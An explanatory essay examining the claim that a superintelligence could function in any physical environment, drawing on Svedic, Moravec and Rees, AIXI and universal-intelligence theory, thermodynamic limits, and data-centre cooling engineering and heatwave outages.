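# Could a superintelligence function in any environment? What machines need from the places they run in

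## The claim, and what any computer needs from its surroundings

Environment-independence is the idea that a sufficiently advanced machine could function in virtually any physical surroundings, from a desert to the seabed to the vacuum between planets. Writers usually apply it to a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability at virtually all tasks people care about. Its starting point is that computers do not breathe, drink or eat, and that space probes already work in places that would kill an unprotected person within minutes. Several writers also conclude that advanced machines would have little use for the Earth. But a computer needs a supply of energy, somewhere for its heat to go and, sooner or later, spare parts, and both claims depend on whether its surroundings can provide them.

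Zeljko Svedic, a Croatian entrepreneur whose company tests programmers' skills automatically, stated the claim plainly in a blog essay called "Singularity and the anthropocentric bias". The essay was online by 27 May 2015, the date of a reply to it. Svedic, who does not claim to be an AI researcher, argues that species mostly fight over resources they both need, and that a superintelligence would need different resources than people do. The essay compares the habitats of humans and computers under five headings: materials, energy, temperature, pressure and land.

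People constantly need oxygen, water and food, while a finished computer takes in almost no material. This difference is easy to overstate, because making a computer consumes very pure silicon, copper and many rarer elements. Machines seem to have a clearer advantage in energy. People have to get their energy from food, which ties them to farmland, while a computer can run on anything that turns a generator or lights a solar panel. Svedic's example is the constant, strong sunlight available in space.

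People are most vulnerable to extremes of temperature and pressure. The body's core must stay near 37 °C, and a person needs enough oxygen pressure to stay conscious. Svedic treats these extremes as benefits for a machine: "Polar cold is great for cooling, vacuum is great for producing electronics". People also need land. In an essay that Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, discussed in November 2025, the Harvard planetary scientist Robin Wordsworth gives 3 to 10 hectares as the typical ecological footprint of one person in an industrialised country. Svedic thinks a superintelligence could settle deserts, ocean depths or deep space instead.

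Svedic infers from this that our habitat would be of little use to a superintelligence, and that it would probably go elsewhere and leave people alone. Whether it would do so is partly a question about motives. The reply of 27 May, World of Weird Things' *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (2015), objects that such a system would need vast amounts of space and energy, both of which humans currently control. Even if deep space suits electronics better than Earth does, the first superintelligence would start out in a building and on a power line that belong to somebody.

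Each of the five headings can be checked against existing hardware. Engineers have run servers in cold climates and on the seabed, put computers into orbit, landed electronics on Venus and Mars, and sent robots into wrecked reactors. Svedic argues from general principles, and data from these machines can add numbers to that argument.

### Earlier and later versions

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument before Svedic did, in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992). He wrote that people are adapted to Earth and badly equipped for space, whereas machines had already gone farther and seen more despite being roughly as flexible as insects. Once machines became smarter, he argued, "space will be theirs".

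A year later, in *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec wrote that the first fully automated companies would sit in ordinary industrial areas near cities. With no workers to house, they would then move to cheaper sites that people find unpleasant, such as deserts, poisoned ground, deep mines, remote regions and places with extreme heat or cold. After that they would expand into the solar system. Moravec thought the sunlit vacuum there, though deadly to living things, was benign for mechanics, electronics and optics. A company could send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid or a minor moon, where it would use local material and energy to grow into a facility of almost any size.

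Moravec's machines leave Earth for different reasons than Svedic's. They go partly because large structures and energies are cheap in space, and partly because human voters push them out with high taxes on big, dangerous facilities on Earth. Humans who want to turn themselves into something more powerful have to give up the right to live on Earth. Moravec is therefore good support for the view that machines could live elsewhere, but much weaker support for the view that they would find the Earth useless, since nobody would need taxes to push them out if they did.

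The cosmologist Martin Rees reached a similar conclusion from astronomy. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), he wrote that the Earth's biosphere is "not a constraint for advanced AI" and is far from optimal for it. He expects space to be the preferred location because robotic builders would have the most room there. Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio later applied the same reasoning to aliens in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They argue that life needs a planetary surface to get started, but that fully electronic intelligences would need neither liquid water nor an atmosphere, and might even prefer zero gravity for building very large things.

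People still make the claim in this form. One commenter on the Centauri Dreams article wrote that even a re-engineered human would need some supporting environment in space, whereas a machine can be "naked".

These arguments mostly work by listing what a human needs and crossing off what a computer can do without, which leaves almost nothing. Rees, for example, points out that chemical and metabolic limits constrain the size and processing power of organic brains but not of silicon computers. That is true, but silicon has limits of its own, above all heat. Those limits get little attention in these short, speculative essays, so the essays are better evidence that the idea seems natural than that it is right.

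*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, makes a more careful version of the claim. It lists substrate independence, the ability of the same program to run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer, among the advantages of digital over biological minds. An AI could therefore move from an ageing machine to a new one, perhaps even while running, and so outlast its hardware. Operators could also copy it exactly, memories included, or halt it and resume it later. The paper also states that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and it names physical limits that would still apply, including the speed of light and the energy needed to erase information.

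Substrate independence does not imply environment independence. A program that can run on any of a thousand computers still needs one of them to be running. If all thousand sit in halls at room temperature, the program depends on room temperature as much as they do. Substrate independence does allow the program to run on another machine if one is lost, and to use hardware designed for harsh places if somebody builds it.

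### Two meanings of "environment"

The word "environment" is a second source of confusion. Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to do well in many environments, and a reader could take this to mean that a superintelligence would, by definition, be able to function on Venus.

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) has the best-known definition of this kind. It condenses ten definitions by psychologists into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where "environments" covers environments, situations, tasks and problems. Genewein and colleagues define an environment more formally, as dynamics combined with a reward function. The dynamics are how the situation changes over time and in response to the agent's actions, and what the agent perceives of it. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome. This is a task environment, and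 chess is an example. The rules and the opponent's replies make up the dynamics, and winning earns the reward. Theorists have defined a single agent, AIXI, for all computable environments of this sort.

A physical environment is a place with a temperature, pressure, chemistry, radiation level, energy supply and available materials, none of which are part of the rules of chess.

Moravec's chess example shows how much a program's task environment can differ from its physical environment. Moravec called a typical chess program a mind without a body, because it works on a compact mathematical representation of the position and does not represent the wooden pieces or the opponent's stare. Yet the two grandmaster-level chess computers he mentions at Carnegie Mellon were each the size of a desk, so a mind that needed no body for its task still depended on a large physical machine. Moravec recognised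 this dependence in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, where disembodied minds earn their living by trading for memory space and computing cycles, and some do the equivalent of manual labour, converting raw parts of the universe into more computer.

The two meanings are connected in one way. Designing a chip that tolerates heat, or a radiator that weighs less, is a task, so a system that is superhuman at all tasks would be superhuman at this one. Greater intelligence should therefore widen the range of places where machines can work. But building a machine from the design still takes materials, energy and time at the place in question. How much intelligence can save on those is an engineering question that no definition of intelligence can settle.

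### Surviving, operating and self-sustaining

"Function", like "environment", can mean more than one thing. In the weakest sense, a machine functions if it survives, meaning that it stays intact. A phone left switched off in a drawer for a year survives the year. In the next sense, a machine functions if it operates, meaning that it computes at a useful rate. A laptop in use on a kitchen table is operating. A phone that shuts itself down on a hot car dashboard and works again in the shade survived the dashboard but could not operate there.

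Under the strongest reading, the machine sustains itself, supplying its own energy and making its own replacement parts without outside help. No household machine does this. A solar garden lamp collects its own energy but cannot replace its battery when it wears out. A dandelion in a pavement crack can both collect energy and grow new parts, using light, air, water and a little dirt. Centauri Dreams reports that Wordsworth makes the same comparison with bacteria, since even the simplest bacterium can grow and no machine built so far can. Even a reader there who argued for self-reproducing machines made an exception for high-tech components, which somebody would still have to supply. That is a large exception for a thinking machine, because it presumably covers the processors.

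Different parts of the argument need different readings. Svedic remarks that a journey of a few hundred years to a nearby star is no problem for a being that lives forever. A machine that is switched off for the trip only has to survive it, and digital minds have an advantage because halting a program does it no harm, as long as the storage medium lasts. Moravec's seed colony on an asteroid requires the strongest reading, as does any claim that machines could leave the Earth for good. Evidence that a computer operated somewhere for a few months, on power and parts from Earth, is far from enough to support either.

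### Power in, heat out

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. A processor works by pushing electric charge back and forth through materials that resist the flow, and this warms the chip. The little energy that leaves as light or as signals along a cable turns into heat somewhere else. A server that draws 10 kilowatts therefore produces about as much heat as a 10-kilowatt heater, and its temperature rises until it loses heat as fast as it draws power.

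Heat can leave a computer in three ways. Conduction moves it through materials that touch, such as from a chip into the metal plate on top of it. Convection carries it away in a moving fluid such as air or water. Radiation sends it out as electromagnetic waves, mostly infrared at the temperatures computers run at, and is the only one that works across a vacuum.

Nvidia rates its DGX B200, a server with eight AI processors, at about 14.3 kilowatts at full load. To remove that much heat with air that warms by 15 °C, the fans have to move about 0.8 cubic metres of ordinary sea-level air every second. In thin air, they would have to move a far larger volume. Water that warms by 10 °C can remove the same heat with a flow of about a third of a litre per second. Heat flows by itself only from hotter things to cooler ones, so in a place hotter than the chip can bear, the machine needs a refrigerator,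 which uses more power and adds heat of its own.

For radiation there is a simple formula, the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the power a surface radiates in watts, A is its area in square metres, and T is its absolute temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). The emissivity ε is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter; a mirror is near 0 and most paints are near 0.9. The physical constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.

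Temperature matters most, because a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A surface at 27 °C (300 K) with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates about 410 watts per square metre, so the DGX B200 would need about 35 square metres of it. At 77 °C (350 K) it radiates about 770 watts per square metre, and 19 square metres would be enough. A hotter radiator can therefore be smaller, but only if the electronics it cools can tolerate the higher temperature.

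The formula gives the heat a surface radiates, but the surface also absorbs radiation from its surroundings. An unclothed adult has about 1.8 square metres of skin at around 33 °C, which radiates nearly 900 watts, several times what the body produces. In a room with walls at 20 °C, the skin absorbs about 740 watts from the walls, so the net loss is roughly 140 watts. The radiator areas above assume a view of dark, cold sky, and sunlight or a warm planet in view would increase the required areas.

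### The enclosure

An adult at rest uses about 100 watts, or roughly 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, and the brain accounts for about 20 of those watts. The DGX B200 draws as much power as some 140 people at rest, or 700 brains. A machine like this needs no food, but it does need a lot of electricity. These figures don't measure whether people or machines think more efficiently, since one such server can answer many users at once.

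Svedic's side can fairly reply that the server's power demand is easy to meet. In a sunny place, where solar panels average 40 to 50 watts per square metre over day and night, about 300 to 360 square metres of them would power the server, with batteries. That is about a hundredth of the low end of Wordsworth's footprint for one person. But the human footprint includes the land used to produce a person's food and goods, while the panel area leaves out the mines and chip factories needed to make the server and the panels. The panel area is therefore the right figure for a machine that only has to operate, but it is much too small for one that has to sustain itself.

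Every device also has an operating range, the span of temperature, radiation and other conditions within which it works. An ordinary air-cooled server needs a steady voltage and air near room temperature, with little dust and no condensation. Few places on Earth provide that all year, so people build enclosures, spaces that keep conditions within the machine's range whatever the weather outside. Data halls and spacecraft hulls are both enclosures.

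People do the same for themselves. Quartz's *we should stop sending humans into space* argues for sending robots instead, and notes that most of the Earth's surface is largely uninhabitable for humans without protective clothing and technology. Despite their weak bodies, humans spend the winter at the South Pole and live for months in orbit. They can do this because they bring a habitable room with them, not because the human body functions in any environment. A server on another planet would likewise depend on its heated, shielded box, so an account of what the machine needs should include the box, its power supply and whatever delivered it.

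A machine's enclosure can be much simpler than a human's. The machine needs no oxygen, food or toilet, it can do without air if conduction and radiation carry off its heat, and it may well restart after a week without power. These differences explain why probes have reached the outer planets while people have gone no farther than the Moon. But the machine still needs an enclosure unless its hardware can already operate in the local conditions. Otherwise, to be more independent of its environment, it must be able to build and repair that enclosure from materials it finds there.

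## AIXI, an agent defined for every computable environment

The most general claims about machine intelligence come from mathematics. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an idealised agent intended to do as well as possible across all the environments that a computer program could describe. These include chess, a stock market and a simulated planet. If any theory supports the idea that a superintelligence could function in any environment, it should be this one, but whether it does depends on what the theorems assume about the agent.

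### A score for generality

Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition of intelligence into a number. In the setup of *Universal Intelligence*, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation together with a reward between 0 and 1. The score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. The agent π (pi) is any rule that picks the next action from the history so far, and μ (mu) is a single environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Σ means adding up the results for all computable environments.

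The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to environment μ. Each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves its weight, so simple environments count for most of the score. Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests rely on the same principle. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the next number.

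A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. The first is a game that rewards the agent for switching between "up" and "down". The second is a playground slide, where the agent must give up a small reward now to climb and collect a larger one next turn, and the third is chess. The program lengths and rewards are invented, and a real chess program would be much longer than 10 bits.

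| Environment | Program length | Weight | Chess specialist's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Slide | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1.0 | 0 |

The specialist scores 0.0125 + 0.00625 + 0.00098, or about 0.020. The learner scores 0.1 + 0.0375 + 0, or about 0.138, seven times as much. Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learning program for the same reason.

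Perfect chess adds less than a thousandth to the specialist's score. A detailed description of any real place, with its weather, chemistry and terrain, would also need a long program, so it would have a tiny weight. An agent could therefore fail completely in that place and still score very close to the maximum.

### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, weighted as above. After each turn, it updates the weights by how well each hypothesis predicted what it observed. It then plans using all the remaining hypotheses at once.

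*Universal Intelligence* describes a game in which two coins are tossed and the player wins them by guessing the number of heads. A simplified AIXI could start with two hypotheses, that the coins are fair and that they always land heads, each with a weight of one half. The first toss shows two heads. Fair coins do this a quarter of the time and trick coins do it every time, so the weights move to 0.2 for fair and 0.8 for trick. A guess of "two" now wins with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85, while a guess of "one" wins with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the agent guesses "two". If a coin ever lands tails, the weight of the trick hypothesis falls permanently to zero.

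The full AIXI does this with infinitely many hypotheses and looks more than one turn ahead. For each possible action, it works through the perceptions that might follow, the best reply to each, and so on, then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward. This lookahead gets an agent up the slide. It also makes AIXI explore, since an action that reveals which hypothesis is true can gain more reward later than it loses now.

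No computer can run AIXI. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI's actions are too. If a program could compute them, a second program could run a copy of it, see which action AIXI was about to take, and reward only the alternative. The second program would be a computable environment, so AIXI would learn to predict it and switch to the rewarded action, and the first program would then be wrong about what AIXI does. Approximations exist and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for only linear gains.

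### Best on average, and the trap

The optimality theorem shows that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. But AIXI "does not achieve the highest reward in every individual environment", as Genewein and colleagues write. An agent built for one environment can outperform AIXI there from the first move.

In some pairs of environments no agent can do well in both. Hutter gives an example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, where the very first action decides everything that follows:

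| First action | Reward per turn in World A | Reward per turn in World B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 forever | 0 forever |
| Right | 0 forever | 1 forever |

After m turns the agent has either m units of reward or none. It has no evidence about which world it is in until it acts, and by then it can't change the outcome. An agent that flips a coin can expect m/2 in each world, and no agent can guarantee a higher expected reward in both. If the agent has good reason to give World A a weight of 3/4, going left has the highest expected reward, 3m/4, but still earns nothing in World B.

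Hutter thinks it fairer to count this as one wrong decision than as m lost rewards, because nobody should blame an agent much for lacking information. That is a sensible way to grade intelligence, but for a physical machine the lost rewards are what matter, because a machine that burns out its processor can't act again.

Legg and Hutter make a similar concession with a story. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has learned to answer "Yes", but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter take intelligence to mean choosing what is most likely to succeed given the evidence, even though that choice can sometimes be fatal.

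The trap is also a small case of the "no free lunch" theorems associated with David Wolpert. Roughly, under these theorems, all search methods, including blind guessing, perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weights. With equal weights on World A and World B, every agent averages m/2. Some critics concluded from the theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that their measure does not use equal weights. It assumes that simple worlds are more likely, and AIXI's advantage comes from that assumption. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to this appeal to Occam's razor, though it praises judging agents over a wide range of environments. The assumption has served science well, but a theorem that starts from it cannot guarantee success in a particular environment.

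### The choice of reference machine

The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, because a program's length varies with the language it is written in. K(μ) assumes one fixed language, that of a "universal Turing machine", an abstract computer that can run every program. The choice hardly matters for pure prediction, since changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there is no such guarantee for an agent that has to act.

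The main example is the "dogmatic prior". For any fixed habit, such as always pressing the left button, one can construct a reference machine that gives a very high weight to the hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent keeps to the habit, but gives no reward ever again after the agent first breaks it. If the construction's single parameter is set to 0.01, AIXI gives this hypothesis about 99 per cent of the weight. It then expects a reward of at most about 0.01 from breaking the habit, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it keeps to the habit as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never learns that the hypothesis is false, because pressing the left button produces the same observations either way.

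The resulting behaviour can be worse than chance. If the task is to predict a string of bits and the habit gets every third bit right, AIXI earns an average reward of 1/3, while flipping a coin would earn it 1/2. Leike and Hutter also found reference machines on which "do nothing" ranks as almost the most intelligent policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops a time-limited version of AIXI from taking any action.

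Hutter had also written in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent can match it in every environment and beat it in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent, however foolish, has this property, because for any agent one can write an environment that rewards only that agent's choices.

These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. The results do not imply that a sensibly built system would behave this way. But nobody had found an agreed test for which machines count as natural, so Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

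Forcing the agent to explore more partly solves this problem. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp eventually does well on average whichever reference machine it uses, but it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. Exploring this way loses some reward in a mathematical environment, but it could make a physical agent lose its only power supply.

### What the formalism leaves out

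AIXI is separate from the world it acts on. In the equations, the agent is a rule that receives symbols and sends symbols back, and the environment is everything else. AIXI has no body, and the computation that chooses its actions has no physical location.

The theory also ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent is efficient or works from an absurdly large table of ready-made answers. Thinking takes no time either, because the agent and environment take turns and the environment waits until the agent finishes its calculation. A real machine deciding how to brake during a landing keeps falling while it calculates.

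Finally, nothing in the environment can damage the agent's ability to think. To illustrate their notation, Legg and Hutter use an environment with three possible perceptions: "cold" with reward 0, "warm" with reward 1 and "hot" with reward 0.3. However hot it gets, the agent receives only the word "hot" and a lower reward, then chooses its next action as well as before. Real heat slows a processor, introduces errors and eventually destroys it. The mathematics does allow an environment to stop sending perceptions, which one could read as the agent's death. Leike and Hutter mention this reading but add that nothing depends on it, because the feature is mainly a technical convenience.

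A defender of environment-independence can reasonably reply that physical places are computable environments too, if a computer can simulate every finite physical process, as most researchers accept. Genewein and colleagues state that AIXI's optimality would then include all physically realisable environments. One could write a program that simulates Venus's hot surface, its acid clouds and a robot with cameras and arms, and reward the agent for keeping the robot working. AIXI would control that robot as well as the evidence allowed, on average over its hypotheses.

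But only the robot is on Venus. Its cameras, arms and batteries are part of the environment μ, and they can melt. The agent π, which computes what the arms should do, has no temperature and draws no power. It is like an operator on Earth with a perfect radio link and unlimited time to think. This is a reasonable model of remote control, but environment-independence is a claim about where the computation itself could run.

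### Attempts to put the agent back in the world

Ordinary AIXI considers only computable environments, and since AIXI is not computable, it cannot represent a world that contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a project that included Hutter, tries to address this limitation with a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with everything else. These agents consider whole "universes", each of which contains both the agent and its surroundings.

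This changes how they behave towards others like themselves. Suppose two identical copies of an agent must each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each would gain by defecting whatever the other did. An agent that sees its choice as separate from the world defects, while one that predicts its own behaviour can reason that its copy will choose as it does, and so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents can form consistent predictions of one another without an endless regress of "it predicts that I predict". These agents include themselves in the world they predict, but energy and damage are separate problems, because an agent can have an accurate model of itself without having to power or repair the computer that runs the model.

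In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Timothy Bennett argues that the idea of intelligent software is mistaken. Descartes thought that an immaterial mind steered the body through the pineal gland. Bennett thinks AI researchers repeat this error by treating software as the mind and hardware as the body, which he calls "computational dualism". He represents the relationship as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is a program, f₂ is whatever interprets it and f₃ is the world in which it succeeds or fails. The result depends on how f₂ interprets f₁, so a claim about f₁ alone is incomplete. Bennett proposes describing mind, body and surroundings as one system. In that description, the body limits how useful intelligence can be, and he expects general AI to be safer but more limited than theorists have supposed.

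Bennett's premise that software is only ever "the configuration of hardware" is sound, and it is a problem for the idea of a superintelligence as pure code that could run anywhere. His argument from AIXI is weaker than it looks, though. Leike and Hutter's result concerns the abstract language used to measure simplicity, and Bennett applies it to physical chips through an analogy that he admits abuses the notation. Substrate independence also counts against the argument, since changing the hardware need not change what a program computes.

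Another approach is to measure intelligence relative to energy use. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, note that the Legg–Hutter score ignores physical resources and propose two measures in bits per joule. The first is how much new information a system gains about its environment for each joule it uses. The second is a measure of control, defined as how much information the system's actions can carry into its own later sensor readings per joule. At room temperature, the theoretical ceiling for learning is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, far beyond any existing hardware. This ceiling follows from the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit.

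Takahashi and Hayashi's most useful point is that a machine's measured efficiency depends on which energy is counted. A machine that learns a billion bits on one megajoule achieves 1,000 bits per joule, but if its cooling plant uses another, uncounted megajoule, the true figure is 500. They prove that this distortion can be unlimited in principle. A system that receives blank memory from outside can store information while releasing almost no heat of its own, because the energy needed to blank the memory was used elsewhere. They therefore ask researchers to state an accounting boundary before comparing machines. Even then, the numbers hold only for a given benchmark, so they cannot replace Υ as a universal score.

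Energy limits what a system can work out as well as where it can run. In an earlier attempt to add physical units to this theory, *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, Özkural (2015) calculated that the energy needed to find the right model of something from scratch doubles with each additional bit of the model's complexity. Using the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations so far, he found that a search using that many operations could not be sure of discovering anything more complex than about 400 bits. Özkural stresses that real learners avoid this limit by building on what they already know. AIXI's definition does not take the limit into account.

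### Limits on a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues, whose team includes both Legg and Hutter, list six kinds of limit that would bind any superintelligence:

| Kind of limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | How fast signals travel, how fast matter can compute, how much information fits in a finite space, and the energy cost of erasing it |
| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace, which run at the world's own pace |
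| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter are possible at all, and the time, energy and materials that building them takes |
| Ignorance | Prediction and control, because knowledge is incomplete and measurements are imprecise |
| Complexity theory | Problems that need impractically many steps, at least in the worst case |
| Logic | Questions that no program can answer |

The row on physical manipulation matters most for environment-independence. Some arrangements of matter can be described without contradiction but can't be produced with finite space and energy, even by a universal constructor, a hypothetical machine that could build anything physics permits. The rest can be produced, but doing so takes time and resources. AIXI has no comparable limits, because its actions are symbols from a fixed list and sending one uses no resources.

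Genewein and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell from the limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a given feat, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. The same is true of whether it could work in a harsh place. Nobody can prove from the speed of light or the energy needed to erase a bit that no computer could ever run on Venus. No physical law forbids such a computer, but that is poor evidence that a superintelligence could build one there, or do so before its existing hardware failed.

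Every theorem about AIXI assumes a working agent and varies the world around it. But whether a physical machine keeps working depends on its hardware and its surroundings, so generality over task environments does not imply that a machine can function in any physical environment.

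## Data centres on land and under the sea

The most capable AI models of 2026 run in data centres, large halls of servers that companies build where they can get high-capacity power lines, fibre-optic cables and usually water. Developers plan for the largest new sites to draw a gigawatt or more, about the output of a big nuclear reactor. Staff also have to maintain the servers and replace hardware every few years.

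### From the chip to the outside air

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet or "rack" with 72 AI processors, draws about 120 kilowatts, as much as eight DGX B200 servers. Cooling it with air alone would mean blowing nearly 7 cubic metres of air a second through a cabinet the size of a wardrobe, so liquid carries away most of the heat.

Each processor sits against a cold plate, a metal block with fine channels inside. Coolant, usually water with some antifreeze, flows through the channels and picks up the heat. About 3 litres a second is enough for the whole rack if the coolant warms by 10 °C. The coolant then passes through a heat exchanger, where it warms a second loop of water through thin metal walls. The two liquids never mix, which keeps dirt out of the fine channels.

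Pumps send the water in the second loop outdoors, to a cooling tower or a dry cooler. In a cooling tower, the water trickles down through moving air and some of it evaporates, which cools the rest. In a dry cooler, as in a car radiator, fans blow air across finned tubes, and no water escapes. Either way, the outside air limits how cool everything else can be. When the air is too warm, operators add a chiller, which is a large refrigerator.

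### Operating ranges

ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes the temperature and humidity ranges that most of the industry follows. It recommends that air enter servers at 18 to 27 °C and at most 70 per cent relative humidity, or 50 per cent where the air contains corrosive pollutants. The allowable ranges are wider. Electronics Cooling (2019) gives upper limits of 32 °C for one class of equipment and 35 °C for another, with humidity between 20 and 80 per cent; later classes go up to 45 °C. Few if any operators run their halls even at 32 °C, according to TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines*.

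Air can be too damp or too dry for computers. Moisture and polluting gases together corrode metal contacts, and ASHRAE based the latest changes to its guidelines on research into this corrosion. Very dry air lets static electricity build up until it discharges through a component.

Liquid-cooled machines tolerate more heat. ASHRAE's classes for them run from W17 to W45, each named for the highest temperature in °C allowed for the incoming water, with an open-ended class above. Upsite, which sells cooling products, says in *What You Need to Know About ASHRAE's Fifth Edition of Thermal Guidelines* that several manufacturers design for water at about 40 °C and that few systems can run consistently above 45 °C. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its newer Vera Rubin racks would accept water at 45 °C.

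The recommended temperature range for air-cooled servers, though, is roughly that of a comfortable office. Polar cold is useful for cooling, as Svedic says, but the strictest of these classes requires air of at least 15 °C at the server. Operators in cold countries therefore mix winter air with warm exhaust before letting it in.

### Wet-bulb temperature

If you wrap a thermometer in wet cloth and blow air over it, evaporation cools it to the wet-bulb temperature. A cooling tower cannot cool water below this temperature, however large it is. The wet-bulb temperature is far below the air temperature when the air is dry, but equal to it when the air is saturated, because water then condenses as fast as it evaporates.

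The table compares two hot days, on the assumption that a cooling tower gets within 4 °C of the wet-bulb temperature and a dry cooler within 8 °C of the air temperature. Both figures are reasonable for real equipment.

| Outside air | Wet-bulb temperature | Water from a cooling tower | Water from a dry cooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 °C, 20% humidity | 19 °C | 23 °C | 43 °C |
| 35 °C, 80% humidity | 32 °C | 36 °C | 43 °C |

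On the dry day, the tower alone can cool a hall that needs air at 27 °C, but on the humid day the hall needs a chiller. A rack that accepts water at 45 °C can use the dry cooler on both days. If the air reaches 40 °C, though, the dry cooler would deliver water at 48 °C, which is too warm for that rack.

### Water or electricity

Evaporating a kilogram of water at these temperatures absorbs about 2.4 megajoules. One megawatt is one megajoule a second, so removing 1 megawatt of heat by evaporation alone takes 1 ÷ 2.4, or about 0.42 kilograms of water a second. That is about 36 cubic metres a day.

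A gigawatt would take a thousand times as much water, or 420 kilograms a second. That is 36,000 cubic metres a day, enough for the household needs of about 240,000 people at 150 litres each a day. Real sites can need less because some heat leaves by warming the air, and in cold weather they may need little or no evaporation. But evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators have to drain some water and replace it. If they let the minerals reach four times their original concentration, the site takes in 48 cubic metres per megawatt per day rather than 36.

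Scientific American puts the water use of a large data centre at hundreds of thousands of gallons a day. Evaporating 300,000 US gallons (about 1,100 cubic metres) a day would remove roughly 30 megawatts of heat. A gigawatt site that relied on evaporation would need about 30 times as much water.

Companies can avoid most of this water use. Closed-loop cooling circulates the same water inside the building for years, but the heat still has to be released outside. If a dry cooler is enough, it uses electricity mainly for its fans. If the site needs chillers, a typical one might use 1 unit of electricity to move 4 units of heat, so a gigawatt of computing would need another 250 megawatts on a hot day. Generating that electricity may consume water somewhere else. Chips that tolerate warmer coolant ease the trade-off between water and electricity because the site can run without chillers for more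 of the year.

### When the cooling fails

On 19 July 2022 the temperature in eastern England reached 40.3 °C, then a national record. SiliconANGLE's *Google and Oracle suffer outages in UK from record-breaking heatwave* (2022) covers shutdowns at both companies that day. According to Google Cloud's own account, *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022), several cooling systems meant to back each other up failed together at one London data centre at 2:33 pm local time. Engineers first cancelled low-priority jobs across the region to reduce the heat, then switched the building off about three and a half hours after the first failure. They repaired the cooling 4 hours and 8 minutes later. Most services were back 18 hours and 23 minutes after the switch-off, and the last machines took more than 35 hours.

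Two hospital data centres across the city did worse. The NHS trust that ran them had designed each hall as the other's backup (Guy's and St Thomas', 2023). According to a contractor, the cooling units at Guy's were designed for outside air of up to 32 °C, although they had coped with 38 °C in 2019. This time, pressure built up in the units and their safety switches shut them down. The hall, normally at about 20 °C, reached 50.3 °C.

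The failure at St Thomas' is harder to explain. Disks began to fail when its hall was at 36.2 °C, below the manufacturer's limit of 40 °C. Guy's and St Thomas' concluded that heat, ageing equipment and humidity below 20 per cent had probably combined, but could not separate their effects. A broken hose connector delayed staff trying to hose down the outdoor units. The outage affected 371 IT systems, and recovery took weeks. The backup arrangement would have covered most faults at a single site, but the hot weather affected both halls.

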